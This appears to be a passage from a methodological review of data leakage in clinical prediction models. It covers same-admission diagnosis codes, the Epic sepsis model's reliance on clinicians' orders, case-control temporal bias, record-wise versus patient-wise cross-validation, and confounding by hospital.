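A researcher who downloads this record a year later may find appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest in one list of diagnoses, with no times attached.

### Diagnosis codes from the same admission

Hospitals bill for treatment using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues measured how well models given only these codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or medication, would "predict" death in the same admission. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and about 2% of the admissions ended in death.

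On later admissions, the AUC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest and 0.973 for boosted trees. Published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data had lower AUCs. The codes with the most weight explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea was also among the boosted trees' most important predictors. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor complaints when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate low risk.

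Ramadan and colleagues then looked for the same practice in the literature, taking papers in order of citations per year until they had 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes from that admission as predictors. The documentation of both databases warns against this. They did not refit the 37 models, so the count does not show how much each AUC was inflated. Some codes describe conditions the hospital already knew about, such as diabetes, and the AUC of a model that relies mainly on those codes would be less inflated. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the practice is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they have no evidence for it.

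### Treatments and test orders

A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as a predictor can score well by following the doctor's judgement. The order may have a correct timestamp from before t₀, so checking dates will not catch the problem. For similar reasons, *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual "no time machine" rule is too simple.

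Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, showed how much information clinicians' actions contain. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' decisions. With demographic data, admission details and the first day's charges, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that use the full medical record. That AUC is not necessarily too high for a prediction made at the end of the first day, since the charges could be available by then. But it is a poor guide to how useful the models would be for warning doctors about patients they are not yet worried about.

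### The Epic sepsis model

The purpose of predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is to warn early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model, which included antibiotics among its predictors.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own centre in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) who had not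 received antibiotics in good time.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two AUCs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, when Epic developed the model, it defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic also identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official clinical criteria. The difference between the AUCs therefore reflects changes in hospital, outcome definition and timing together.

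In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of timing by changing only which predictions counted, keeping the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same. Their data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They assigned each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced before the cut-off.

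| Predictions included | AUC | Alerts followed by sepsis | Sepsis cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which can show that tissues lack oxygen. In that row the model did no better than chance, and 5% of its alerts were correct, about the same as if a hospital picked patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row still includes many predictions made after a clinician suspected sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.53 when predictions were cut off at the blood culture order alone, and was 0.61 when they were cut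 off at the fluids order alone.

Predicting earlier is also harder for a model that doesn't rely on clinicians' orders, because the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. When they applied the same restriction, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, which suggests that a good part of that fall came from predicting earlier and the rest from reliance on orders. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered sepsis patients' scores relative to other patients', because a patient whose window closes after a few hours has fewer chances to reach a high score than one who stays for days.

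Even a cut-off at the formal onset of sepsis can be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition that many models are trained on.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, predicts Sepsis-3, and lets each health system train it on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions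 made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. By this measure, the new version largely no longer depends on clinicians' suspicion. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

The new result has its own weakness, because the model's alerts could prompt the orders that later made a patient a case. Under Sepsis-3, a patient is a case only if clinicians have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and clinicians at all four health systems were receiving the alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

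### Sampling backwards from the diagnosis

The choice of dates can also leak the outcome, even when every predictor is legitimate. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who developed a disease with people who did not. They often take data on those who developed it from a fixed time before diagnosis, such as six months. The model may separate the two groups well, but a doctor cannot know which patients are six months from a diagnosis. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this temporal bias in *Temporal bias in case-control design* (2021). People who will fall ill usually differ more from healthy people as the diagnosis approaches, so using data from shortly before diagnosis makes prediction easier than it will be in practice.

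To show the effect, Yuan and colleagues predicted childbirth from the insurance claims of 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who did not. In the case-control version, the models used one month of claims from three months before the delivery, when every case was pregnant. In the cohort version, the models used everyone's claims from January to predict delivery later that year, so some cases, such as women who gave birth in December, were not yet pregnant in the month the claims covered.

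Models trained on the case-control data did very well when tested on the same kind of data but far worse on the January data, mainly because they missed women who would deliver late in the year, often classing them as non-cases with high confidence. Models trained and tested on January data fell in between. A recurrent neural network, which reads the claims in sequence, beat logistic regression on the case-control test but lost to it on the January test, so the more powerful method was better only at the wrong task. Yuan and colleagues chose childbirth as an extreme example because pregnancy begins abruptly. For a disease that develops slowly, the size of the error depends on how the predictors change over time, which case-control studies usually don't measure.

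A related leak occurs when the records of patients with and without the outcome cover different periods. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes datasets in which the records of patients with sepsis stop at its onset, while those of other patients continue until discharge. A model can then learn that a long stay, or an event typical of the last days of a stay, such as weaning from a ventilator, means no sepsis.

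### Why new folds and new hospitals may not help

Changing how the folds are drawn does not correct for target leakage, because the leakage is in the variables, and the held-out patients' records contain the same late entries as the training records. Splitting by date does not help either. Ramadan and colleagues tested their code-only models on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data, and the AUC was still above 0.97.

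Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticise a published model for new cases of high blood pressure on similar grounds. The model had an AUC of 0.870 on the following year's data, but five of its six most important predictors were drugs for high blood pressure. It may have mostly found people who already had the condition but no recorded diagnosis, and it could find such people just as well in the second year.

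Testing at another hospital has the same limitation if that hospital records its data in the same way. Discharge codes, for example, are recorded too late at any hospital where staff finalise them after discharge. Michigan supplied no data for the original Epic model, so all of Kamran and colleagues' results are external validations. If they had reported only the analysis that counted all predictions up to discharge, their AUC would have been 0.87, higher than Epic's own figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Changing only the window at a single hospital produced a slightly wider range, from 0.47 to 0.87.

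### Finding and preventing the leak

Prevention starts with choosing t₀ before looking at the data. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to check whether each variable is known by then, with help from clinicians and the staff who manage the records. They recommend relying on the time each value was stored, because other timestamps can mislead. In American hospitals, for instance, a mark showing that a diagnosis was present on admission does not make its code a safe predictor. Coders add the mark after they assign the code, so it describes when the condition began, not when the information became available. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided nobody has edited them since in a dispute over payment. Ramadan and colleagues also want each article to state briefly where every class of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

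For case-control studies, Yuan and colleagues suggest a start date that a clinic could also use, such as a birthday or the first day of a year. If that is impractical, researchers can choose a random time before diagnosis for each case, from a period long enough to cover the whole development of the disease.

A finished model's strongest predictors need to be checked for leakage. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues point out that no statistical method can detect target leakage by itself, because a leaked variable looks just like a very good predictor. Someone who knows the clinical work has to ask why each variable is so informative and whether it comes before or after the outcome. An implausibly high AUC is a reason to start checking. Refitting the model without a suspect variable shows how much its performance depends on that variable, as with mechanical ventilation. A large drop does not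 prove leakage, since a legitimate predictor can also be important.

The most direct test is to run the model silently and prospectively. The hospital connects it to live records and stores each score immediately, but does not show the scores to clinicians. Researchers later compare the scores with the outcomes. The model can use only what the record contains when it makes the prediction, so it cannot draw on a discharge code or a late note. Because clinicians do not see the scores, an alert also cannot prompt treatment that then counts as a case.

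Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model in this way at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in 2024. It scored patients every 15 minutes across 198,494 encounters and reached an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported.

Running the model silently does not remove clinicians' suspicion from the data, because the live record also contains their orders, and the new model's inputs still include medication that staff have given. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated Kamran and colleagues' test on the silent scores. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. The lactate restriction also raised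 precision averaged over all thresholds from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that it changed the mix of patients. The lower AUC may therefore reflect a harder comparison as well as some remaining reliance on what doctors already suspected.

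## Several records from the same patient

Even a predictor that is available at the time of prediction can reveal the outcome in cross-validation if the model has trained on other records from the same patient. Many medical datasets contain far more records than people. A brain scan consists of many slices, an hour of electrocardiogram (ECG) contains thousands of heartbeats, and a phone can record thousands of short stretches of movement in a week.

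Record-wise cross-validation assigns individual records to folds at random, so one patient's records can fall in both the training and the test data. Patient-wise cross-validation, also called subject-wise or grouped, assigns patients to folds, so all of a patient's records stay together. If every patient has only one record, the two methods are the same.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with four imaginary people, each of whom always walks at one speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. With record-wise folds, the training data nearly always include other records from the person being tested. A speed of 0.4 appears in the training data only in records from a healthy person,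 so the model correctly classifies a test record with that speed as healthy. The same happens with the other three people, so the accuracy is 100%.

With patient-wise folds, the model has to classify someone whose speed was not in the training data. Suppose it learns a cut-off speed and predicts Parkinson's disease for anyone slower. When the analyst holds out the slower healthy person, the training speeds are 1.0 (healthy), 0.6 and 0.2 (both Parkinson's). The cut-off falls at about 0.8, and the model wrongly classifies the person walking at 0.4 as ill. When the analyst holds out the faster person with Parkinson's disease, the cut-off falls at about 0.3, and the model wrongly classifies that person as healthy. Only the fastest and slowest people are easy to classify, so the accuracy is about 50%. Although walking speed identifies each person in this group perfectly, it is a poor predictor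 of who has the disease.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this problem identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. A model can recognise a patient from the measurements alone, without a name or patient number. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers on movement data to identify the individual participant instead of the diagnosis. With record-wise splits, the classifiers identified the participant correctly every time.

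### How much a patient's other records help

A simple statistical model gives the size of the error exactly. Suppose a study measures the same quantity several times in each patient, and the task is to predict one more measurement:

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is measurement j of patient i, and μ is the population average, which we could estimate almost exactly from a large study. The random intercept bᵢ is patient i's usual level minus μ, and eᵢⱼ is the variation from one measurement to the next. All the bᵢ and eᵢⱼ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. There are no other predictors.

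For a new patient, the best prediction is μ. Its error is bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.0.

For a patient with nine other measurements in the training data, the model can estimate the patient's own level from their average, ȳᵢ. The best prediction is

μ + 0.9 × (ȳᵢ − μ)

The weight is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 instead of 1 because an average of nine measurements still contains some noise. The remaining variance of bᵢ is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the noise in the new measurement adds 1, so the mean squared error is 1.1. With n other measurements, it is 1 + 1/(1 + n).

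An analyst who leaves out one record at a time would estimate an error of 1.1 for a model whose error on new patients is at least 2.0. Collecting more records from the same patients makes the estimate more misleading. With 99 other measurements per patient, the estimate falls to 1.01, while the error on new patients is still at least 2.0.

Record-wise folds can also lead the analyst to choose the wrong model. They give a mean squared error of 1.1 for a model that learns each patient's level and 2.0 for one that predicts μ for everyone. But if the first model matches a new patient to someone in the training data by coincidence and uses that person's level, its error rises to 2.9, because the irrelevant estimate adds a variance of 0.9. The correction by Rabinowicz and Rosset also gives 2.9 for this model, which is 1.1 plus twice the covariance of 0.9 between prediction and outcome.

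### Wearable sensors and smartphones

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while walking, sitting, standing, lying down, and going up and down stairs. The dataset contains 10,299 records, each summarising 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify the activity in each record.

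The record-wise error was about 2%, even with only two people, and hardly changed when the researchers added more people or more folds. The patient-wise error was 27% with two people and two folds. With all 30 people, it was between 7% and 9%, depending on the number of folds. Everyone in this dataset performed all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal which activity they were doing, but the model could still benefit from having learned how that person walks or sits.

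Saeb and colleagues simulated a diagnostic study to find out whether patient-wise or record-wise cross-validation gave the more accurate estimate of error. The simulations had 4 to 32 people, with 100 records per person and ten features, and each trained model was then tested on ten more simulated people. The patient-wise error was close to the error on these new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap was largest in the smallest studies. With few people, larger differences between individuals greatly increased the patient-wise error but not the record-wise error, because record-wise splitting meant the model had been trained on other records from most of the people it was tested on.

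They also reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or smartphones for clinical prediction and found that 28 (45%) had split by record. Among the 47 papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by patient. The papers dealt with different conditions and devices, so the split may not explain all of this difference. Both kinds of paper received about the same number of citations.

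### A test for identity confounding

A lower record-wise error does not by itself prove that a model recognises people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a more direct test:

1. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's records the same new label.
2. The analyst splits the data by record, trains the model on the shuffled labels and calculates the AUC.
3. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the results with the AUC for the real labels.

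Shuffling the labels between people removes any relation between the measurements and the disease, so the AUC on new patients would be about 0.5. But each person still has the same label in the training and test data, so a model that recognises people can score well in cross-validation.

The researchers applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, the AUC with shuffled labels was typically about 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the model had learned to recognize the speakers but little or nothing about the disease. For a screen-tapping task with 22 participants, the real AUC was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so the tapping model had learned something about the disease as well as who was tapping.

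The AUC with shuffled labels was lower in larger groups, which fits the idea that people are harder for a model to tell apart when there are more of them. However, the larger groups also had fewer recordings per person, which may explain part of the decline. The 22 people in the smallest voice group had each made at least 100 recordings, while the 240 in the largest had each made at least 10.

### Brain scans and electrocardiograms

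Many image models process a brain scan one slice at a time, and neighbouring slices of one brain look very similar. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three neural networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They split the data once by patient and once by slice. The table gives the range of test accuracy across the three networks. Every dataset had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing would score 50%.

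| Dataset | People | Patient-wise accuracy | Slice-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's disease, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease, Versilia | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

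With slice-wise folds, the networks did almost as well on random diagnoses as on real ones, so a slice-wise accuracy of 95% is not evidence that a network can detect the disease. Reducing the OASIS data from 200 people to 34 lowered the patient-wise accuracy, as expected with less training data, but slightly raised the slice-wise accuracy for two of the networks. The patient-wise models overfitted heavily, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned networks might have narrowed the gap between slice-wise and patient-wise accuracy.

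Yagis and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study that had reported 96% accuracy on the same 200 people using a slice-wise split. With a similar network, they reached about 97% accuracy using a slice-wise split but only 66% using a patient-wise split.

ECG studies have the same problem when they cut each recording into short pieces. In *End-to-End Convolutional Neural Network Model to Detect and Localize Myocardial Infarction*, Uchiyama, Okada and colleagues (2022) divided recordings from 175 people into one-second images and used a network to detect heart attacks and determine which part of the heart was damaged. With random folds, accuracy was 99.8% for detection and 99.3% for location. When the researchers held out one person at a time, it fell to 93.9% for detection and 69.3% for location.

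The detection figure is less impressive than it looks, because there were about four times as many heart attack images as normal ones, and a model that always predicted "heart attack" would have scored about 80%. For location, the patient-wise test was easier in one respect. It covered seven sites of damage instead of ten, because Uchiyama and colleagues had to leave out the sites for which they had only one patient. In the record-wise test, recognising one of those sites was the same task as recognising the patient.

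*Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram* (Bdir, Jaber and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 220 studies of this kind, 36% of which did not specify how the data were split. In several studies that reported at least 99% accuracy with random splits, accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points lower on separate patients or outside data. In some harder tasks it fell much further, in one case from about 99% to about 55%.

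Electroencephalogram (EEG) studies, which record the brain's electrical activity, often do the same. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 deep-learning studies in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* and concluded that most had split their data by segment instead of by person. They may have overcounted somewhat, because they also counted studies whose authors described cutting recordings into segments but did not mention keeping each person's segments together.

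### Which studies are most affected

The 2026 preprint *Quantifying the Optimism of Naive Cross-Validation for Binary Outcome Prediction* examines a common design in hospital research, in which staff measure the predictors daily but each patient has only one outcome. Its clinical example uses daily oxygen measurements from 101 infants with extremely low birth weight to predict retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is much less flexible than a neural network.

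Record-wise folds raised the AUC by 0.078 for severe retinopathy, which 15 infants developed, and by 0.031 for retinopathy of any severity, which 48 developed. In simulations covering 162 combinations of conditions, the increase ranged from 0.039 to 0.204. Four factors made it larger:

- **Higher intraclass correlation.** This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients (0.5 in the worked example above). The higher it is, the easier it is to tell patients apart.
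- **Higher autocorrelation.** If one day's value closely resembles the previous day's, random folds put near-copies of a held-out record in the training data.
- **Fewer patients.** The model has fewer people to tell apart.
- **A rarer outcome.** A model can achieve a high AUC by memorising the few patients who had it.

In the simulations, patient-wise ten-fold cross-validation differed from leaving out one patient at a time by only 0.002 on average, so ten folds are enough. However, both methods test the model on people from the same study that supplied its training data.

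*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) compared ten types of model on 623 hopping trials by 72 people who had undergone knee ligament surgery. The models used joint movements and forces to predict whether a person was afraid of another injury. Half of the participants had this fear. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Record-wise, ten folds | Patient-wise, one person left out |
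|---|---|---|
| Extra trees (randomised decision trees) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| AdaBoost (a weighted combination of simple models) | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The flexible models appeared far better than logistic regression with record-wise folds, but most of that advantage disappeared when the models classified new people. Logistic regression's performance fell least, probably because a weighted sum of ten features cannot store much information about 72 individuals.

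Even the patient-wise figures may be too high. Before any cross-validation, the researchers reduced 624 features to ten, using statistical tests and a ranking by a model trained to predict fear. They state that no information from the test folds influenced this choice. But they say the ranking used pooled training data, and they mention no separate participants for it. The patient-wise analysis holds out each of the 72 people in turn, so unless the researchers left some people out of the ranking, it used the labels of people on whom they later tested the models. They also ran nested cross-validation, but this does not correct the problem because the selection came before both loops. Any such leak probably affected both columns of the table, so it does not explain the gap between them. A related study by the same group, using the full movement curves and patient-wise testing, reported an accuracy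 of 75.6%, so the movements may well contain some information about fear.

Repeated records also make results look more precise than they are. For extra trees, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.34 across participants, which gives a standard error of about 0.34/√72 = 0.04. Treating the 623 trials as independent would give about 0.02.

A modelling competition offers some evidence that the choice of folds affects which models succeed. *Validation of Clinical Prediction Models with Repeated-Measures Predictors* (2026) describes how five teams used daily vital signs from about 6,000 neonatal intensive care admissions. Only one team held out whole patients when developing its model. Its logistic regression had the highest AUC on the final test data, ahead of a neural network and three tree-based models. With only five teams, the result could also be due to that team's choice of features.

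### The dispute over patient-wise folds

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who reviewed the 2017 article by Saeb and colleagues, disagreed about its advice to split data by patient. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents both reviewers' views and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

Little argued that patient-wise folds can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. If each person's records cluster around their own values, a held-out person's records have a different distribution from everyone else's. He showed this in voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated (average correlation 0.06), so he concluded that the records were effectively independent and that splitting them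 at random could be valid.

That conclusion holds if future recordings will come from the same people. But new patients will have their own clusters of values, so the same mismatch will occur when the model is used on them. The low correlation between successive recordings does not change this, because a correlation calculated within one person is unaffected by anything constant for that person. In the random-intercept example, a patient's measurements vary independently around the patient's own level, so their correlation within that patient is zero. Record-wise folds still give an error of 1.1 instead of 2.0 because the measurements share that level.

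Little also argued that patient-wise folds may cause underfitting. Removing a whole person can remove part of the pattern that the model needs to learn, which would raise the error even without identity confounding. This does happen in very small studies. With two people and two folds, the activity model learned from only one person, so its 27% error is a poor guide to how a model trained on 30 people would perform. More folds reduce this problem. But if the study has too few patients of a certain kind, the final model will also do badly on new patients of that kind, and a fair estimate should include those errors.

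The shuffled-label test shows that underfitting cannot explain the whole gap. Random labels contain no disease pattern for a model to miss, yet record-wise folds gave an AUC of about 0.95. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs of underfitting in their patient-wise models, and they recommend recruiting more people to address it.

Little was right that patient-wise folds do not remove other kinds of confounding. In his example, all the healthy participants in a study are younger than the patients, so a model can score well by detecting age, whether the data are split by record or by person. The EEG data that Brookshire and colleagues used to study Alzheimer's disease have a milder form of this problem. The patients with dementia were 73.9 years old on average, and the comparison group was 63.9. Splitting by person prevents the model from recognising individuals, but the model can still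 use any effect of age on the EEG. Little worried that readers would trust such a result just because the researchers had used the recommended folds. He suggested running both record-wise and patient-wise cross-validation, treating an unexpected difference between the results as a warning, and then removing the cause.

Varoquaux agreed that changing the folds can measure the effect of a confounder but cannot remove it. As an example of a better check, he described a study that predicted age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so the researchers also tested their model on a group chosen so that age and movement were unrelated.

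Varoquaux held that a model's intended use should determine how the folds are chosen. If the model will diagnose new people, its expected error is an average over people it has not seen, so each person's records should all be in either the training data or the test data. If it will predict a known person's future from that person's past, its expected error depends on the data it already has about that person, so the person's records should be in both.

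In their reply, Saeb and colleagues defended patient-wise folds for diagnosis, pointing out that a model in a small record-wise study could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They said they wanted to bet against the stocks of any start-ups that came from relying on record-wise results for diagnosis. They accepted, however, that patient-wise folds do not stop developers from tuning a model to the test data.

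When a model is meant to diagnose new patients, Saeb and colleagues have the better argument, because held-out patients must have the same relation to the training data as future patients will. Little's warning about age concerns which people the researchers recruited, so it is compatible with their advice.

Varoquaux also advised against leaving out one case at a time, and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. An analyst also cannot calculate the AUC from a single held-out patient. If the analyst tunes the model, each patient's records need to stay together in the inner folds too. Otherwise the tuning will favour settings that help the model memorise individual patients.

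### Splitting within patients by time

Some models are meant to make predictions for patients whose earlier data they have already learned from. For example, a device might learn from its owner's first month of data and then warn of worsening symptoms. Patient-wise folds would underestimate how well such a model performs, because they would test it without its owner's earlier data. In the random-intercept example, patient-wise folds would give an error of 2.0 for a device that achieves 1.1 after nine measurements.

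Random folds are still wrong for this purpose. They let the model train on Monday's and Wednesday's records and predict Tuesday's, although a device in use on Tuesday has no data from Wednesday. If the patient's condition changes slowly, the later records can indicate Tuesday's outcome. The analyst needs to train on each person's earlier records and test on later ones, with a gap between the two periods so that the last training records aren't near-copies of the first test records.

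Many hospital models fall between these cases. They start with a new patient and predict better as that patient's data accumulate. An analyst can test such a model by holding out whole patients, entering each one's records in order and recording the model's prediction at every step. In the example, the error would be 2.0 for the first measurement, 1.5 after one earlier measurement and 1.1 after nine. A single average over all records would hide the larger error at the start of a stay, when doctors may most need a prediction.

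### Relatives, paired organs and duplicate files

Keeping each patient's records together is not always enough, because patients can be related to each other. Siblings share genes and often a home, so a model may learn something about one from the other. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend assigning whole families to folds. With 1,000 participants from 500 families and five folds, each model would train on 400 families and be tested on the other 100.

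Relatives' records usually have a much smaller effect than the patient's own. Suppose two siblings' levels in the random-intercept example have a correlation of 0.5. Nine measurements from one sibling then reduce the error for the other from 2.0 to about 1.78, while nine of the patient's own measurements reduce it to 1.1. In the brain-scan experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, splitting families across folds raised the correlation between predicted and actual values by at most 0.02. The effect could be larger in a study of mostly twins, or for a strongly inherited trait.

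Paired organs are more like repeated records, because a person's two eyes, knees or kidneys have the same age, genes and general health. If the two eyes resemble each other as much as two measurements in the example, having one eye in the training data reduces the error for the other from 2.0 to 1.5. Both eyes therefore belong in the same fold if the model will be used on new patients. If the model instead predicts disease in the second eye after a diagnosis in the first, doctors will already have the first eye's results when they use it. The analyst can include those results as predictors and still keep both eyes in one fold.

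Duplicate files are the extreme case, because the model is tested on a record it trained on. When Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately repeated 5%, 10% or 20% of their participants in the data, measured performance rose every time. Duplicates can arise when researchers merge public image collections that share some of the same scans, or when one patient has two hospital numbers. Augmentation, which adds rotated or otherwise altered copies of training images, has a similar effect if the analyst does it before splitting the data.

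Patient-wise folds depend on correct patient identifiers. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* describes a dataset in which the same identifiers appear in the folders for different diagnoses, so the researchers had to combine the diagnosis with the identifier to label each person uniquely. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that some public image collections do not include enough information to tell which images come from the same person. Comparing the files directly will find exact copies, and image-similarity software can find altered ones, but neither can reliably match two different scans of the same patient. An analyst who cannot tell which images belong to the same patient cannot create patient-wise folds, so the accuracy on such a collection is not a sound estimate for new patients.

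## Differences between hospitals, scanners and trials

Patient-wise folds ensure that a model never trains on the people in its test fold. But when a study covers several hospitals, the model still trains on other patients from the same hospitals, which can make the performance estimate too high for a new hospital. The model may identify the hospital from hospital-specific marks in the data and use its outcome rate as a shortcut. The relation between the predictors and the outcome may also differ between hospitals, so a pattern learned at one may not hold at another. Pooled random folds, which mix patients from all hospitals, reveal neither problem because the training data include patients from every hospital in the test fold.

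### Recognising the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients to a study, and the outcome occurs in 30% of patients at the first and 5% at the second. A model that recognises the hospital, and learns nothing else, gives everyone at the first hospital a risk of 30% and everyone at the second a risk of 5%. The first hospital has 300 of the 350 patients with the outcome (85.7%) and 700 of the 1,650 patients without it (42.4%). The model's AUC is therefore

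AUC = 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.424)/2 ≈ 0.72

The AUC counts a pair of patients from the same hospital as half correct, because the model gives both the same risk. Pooled cross-validation would give an AUC of about 0.72, although the model's AUC is 0.5 within each hospital and would be 0.5 at a third hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on other patients from those two institutions, but 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai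 and NIH images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The study used a single patient-wise split, but cross-validation with folds drawn from the pooled data would also have tested the model on the same institutions it was trained on.

Another network correctly identified the institution for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty.

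To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two institutions. They kept the overall rate at 5% but changed how many of the cases came from each institution.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
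| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

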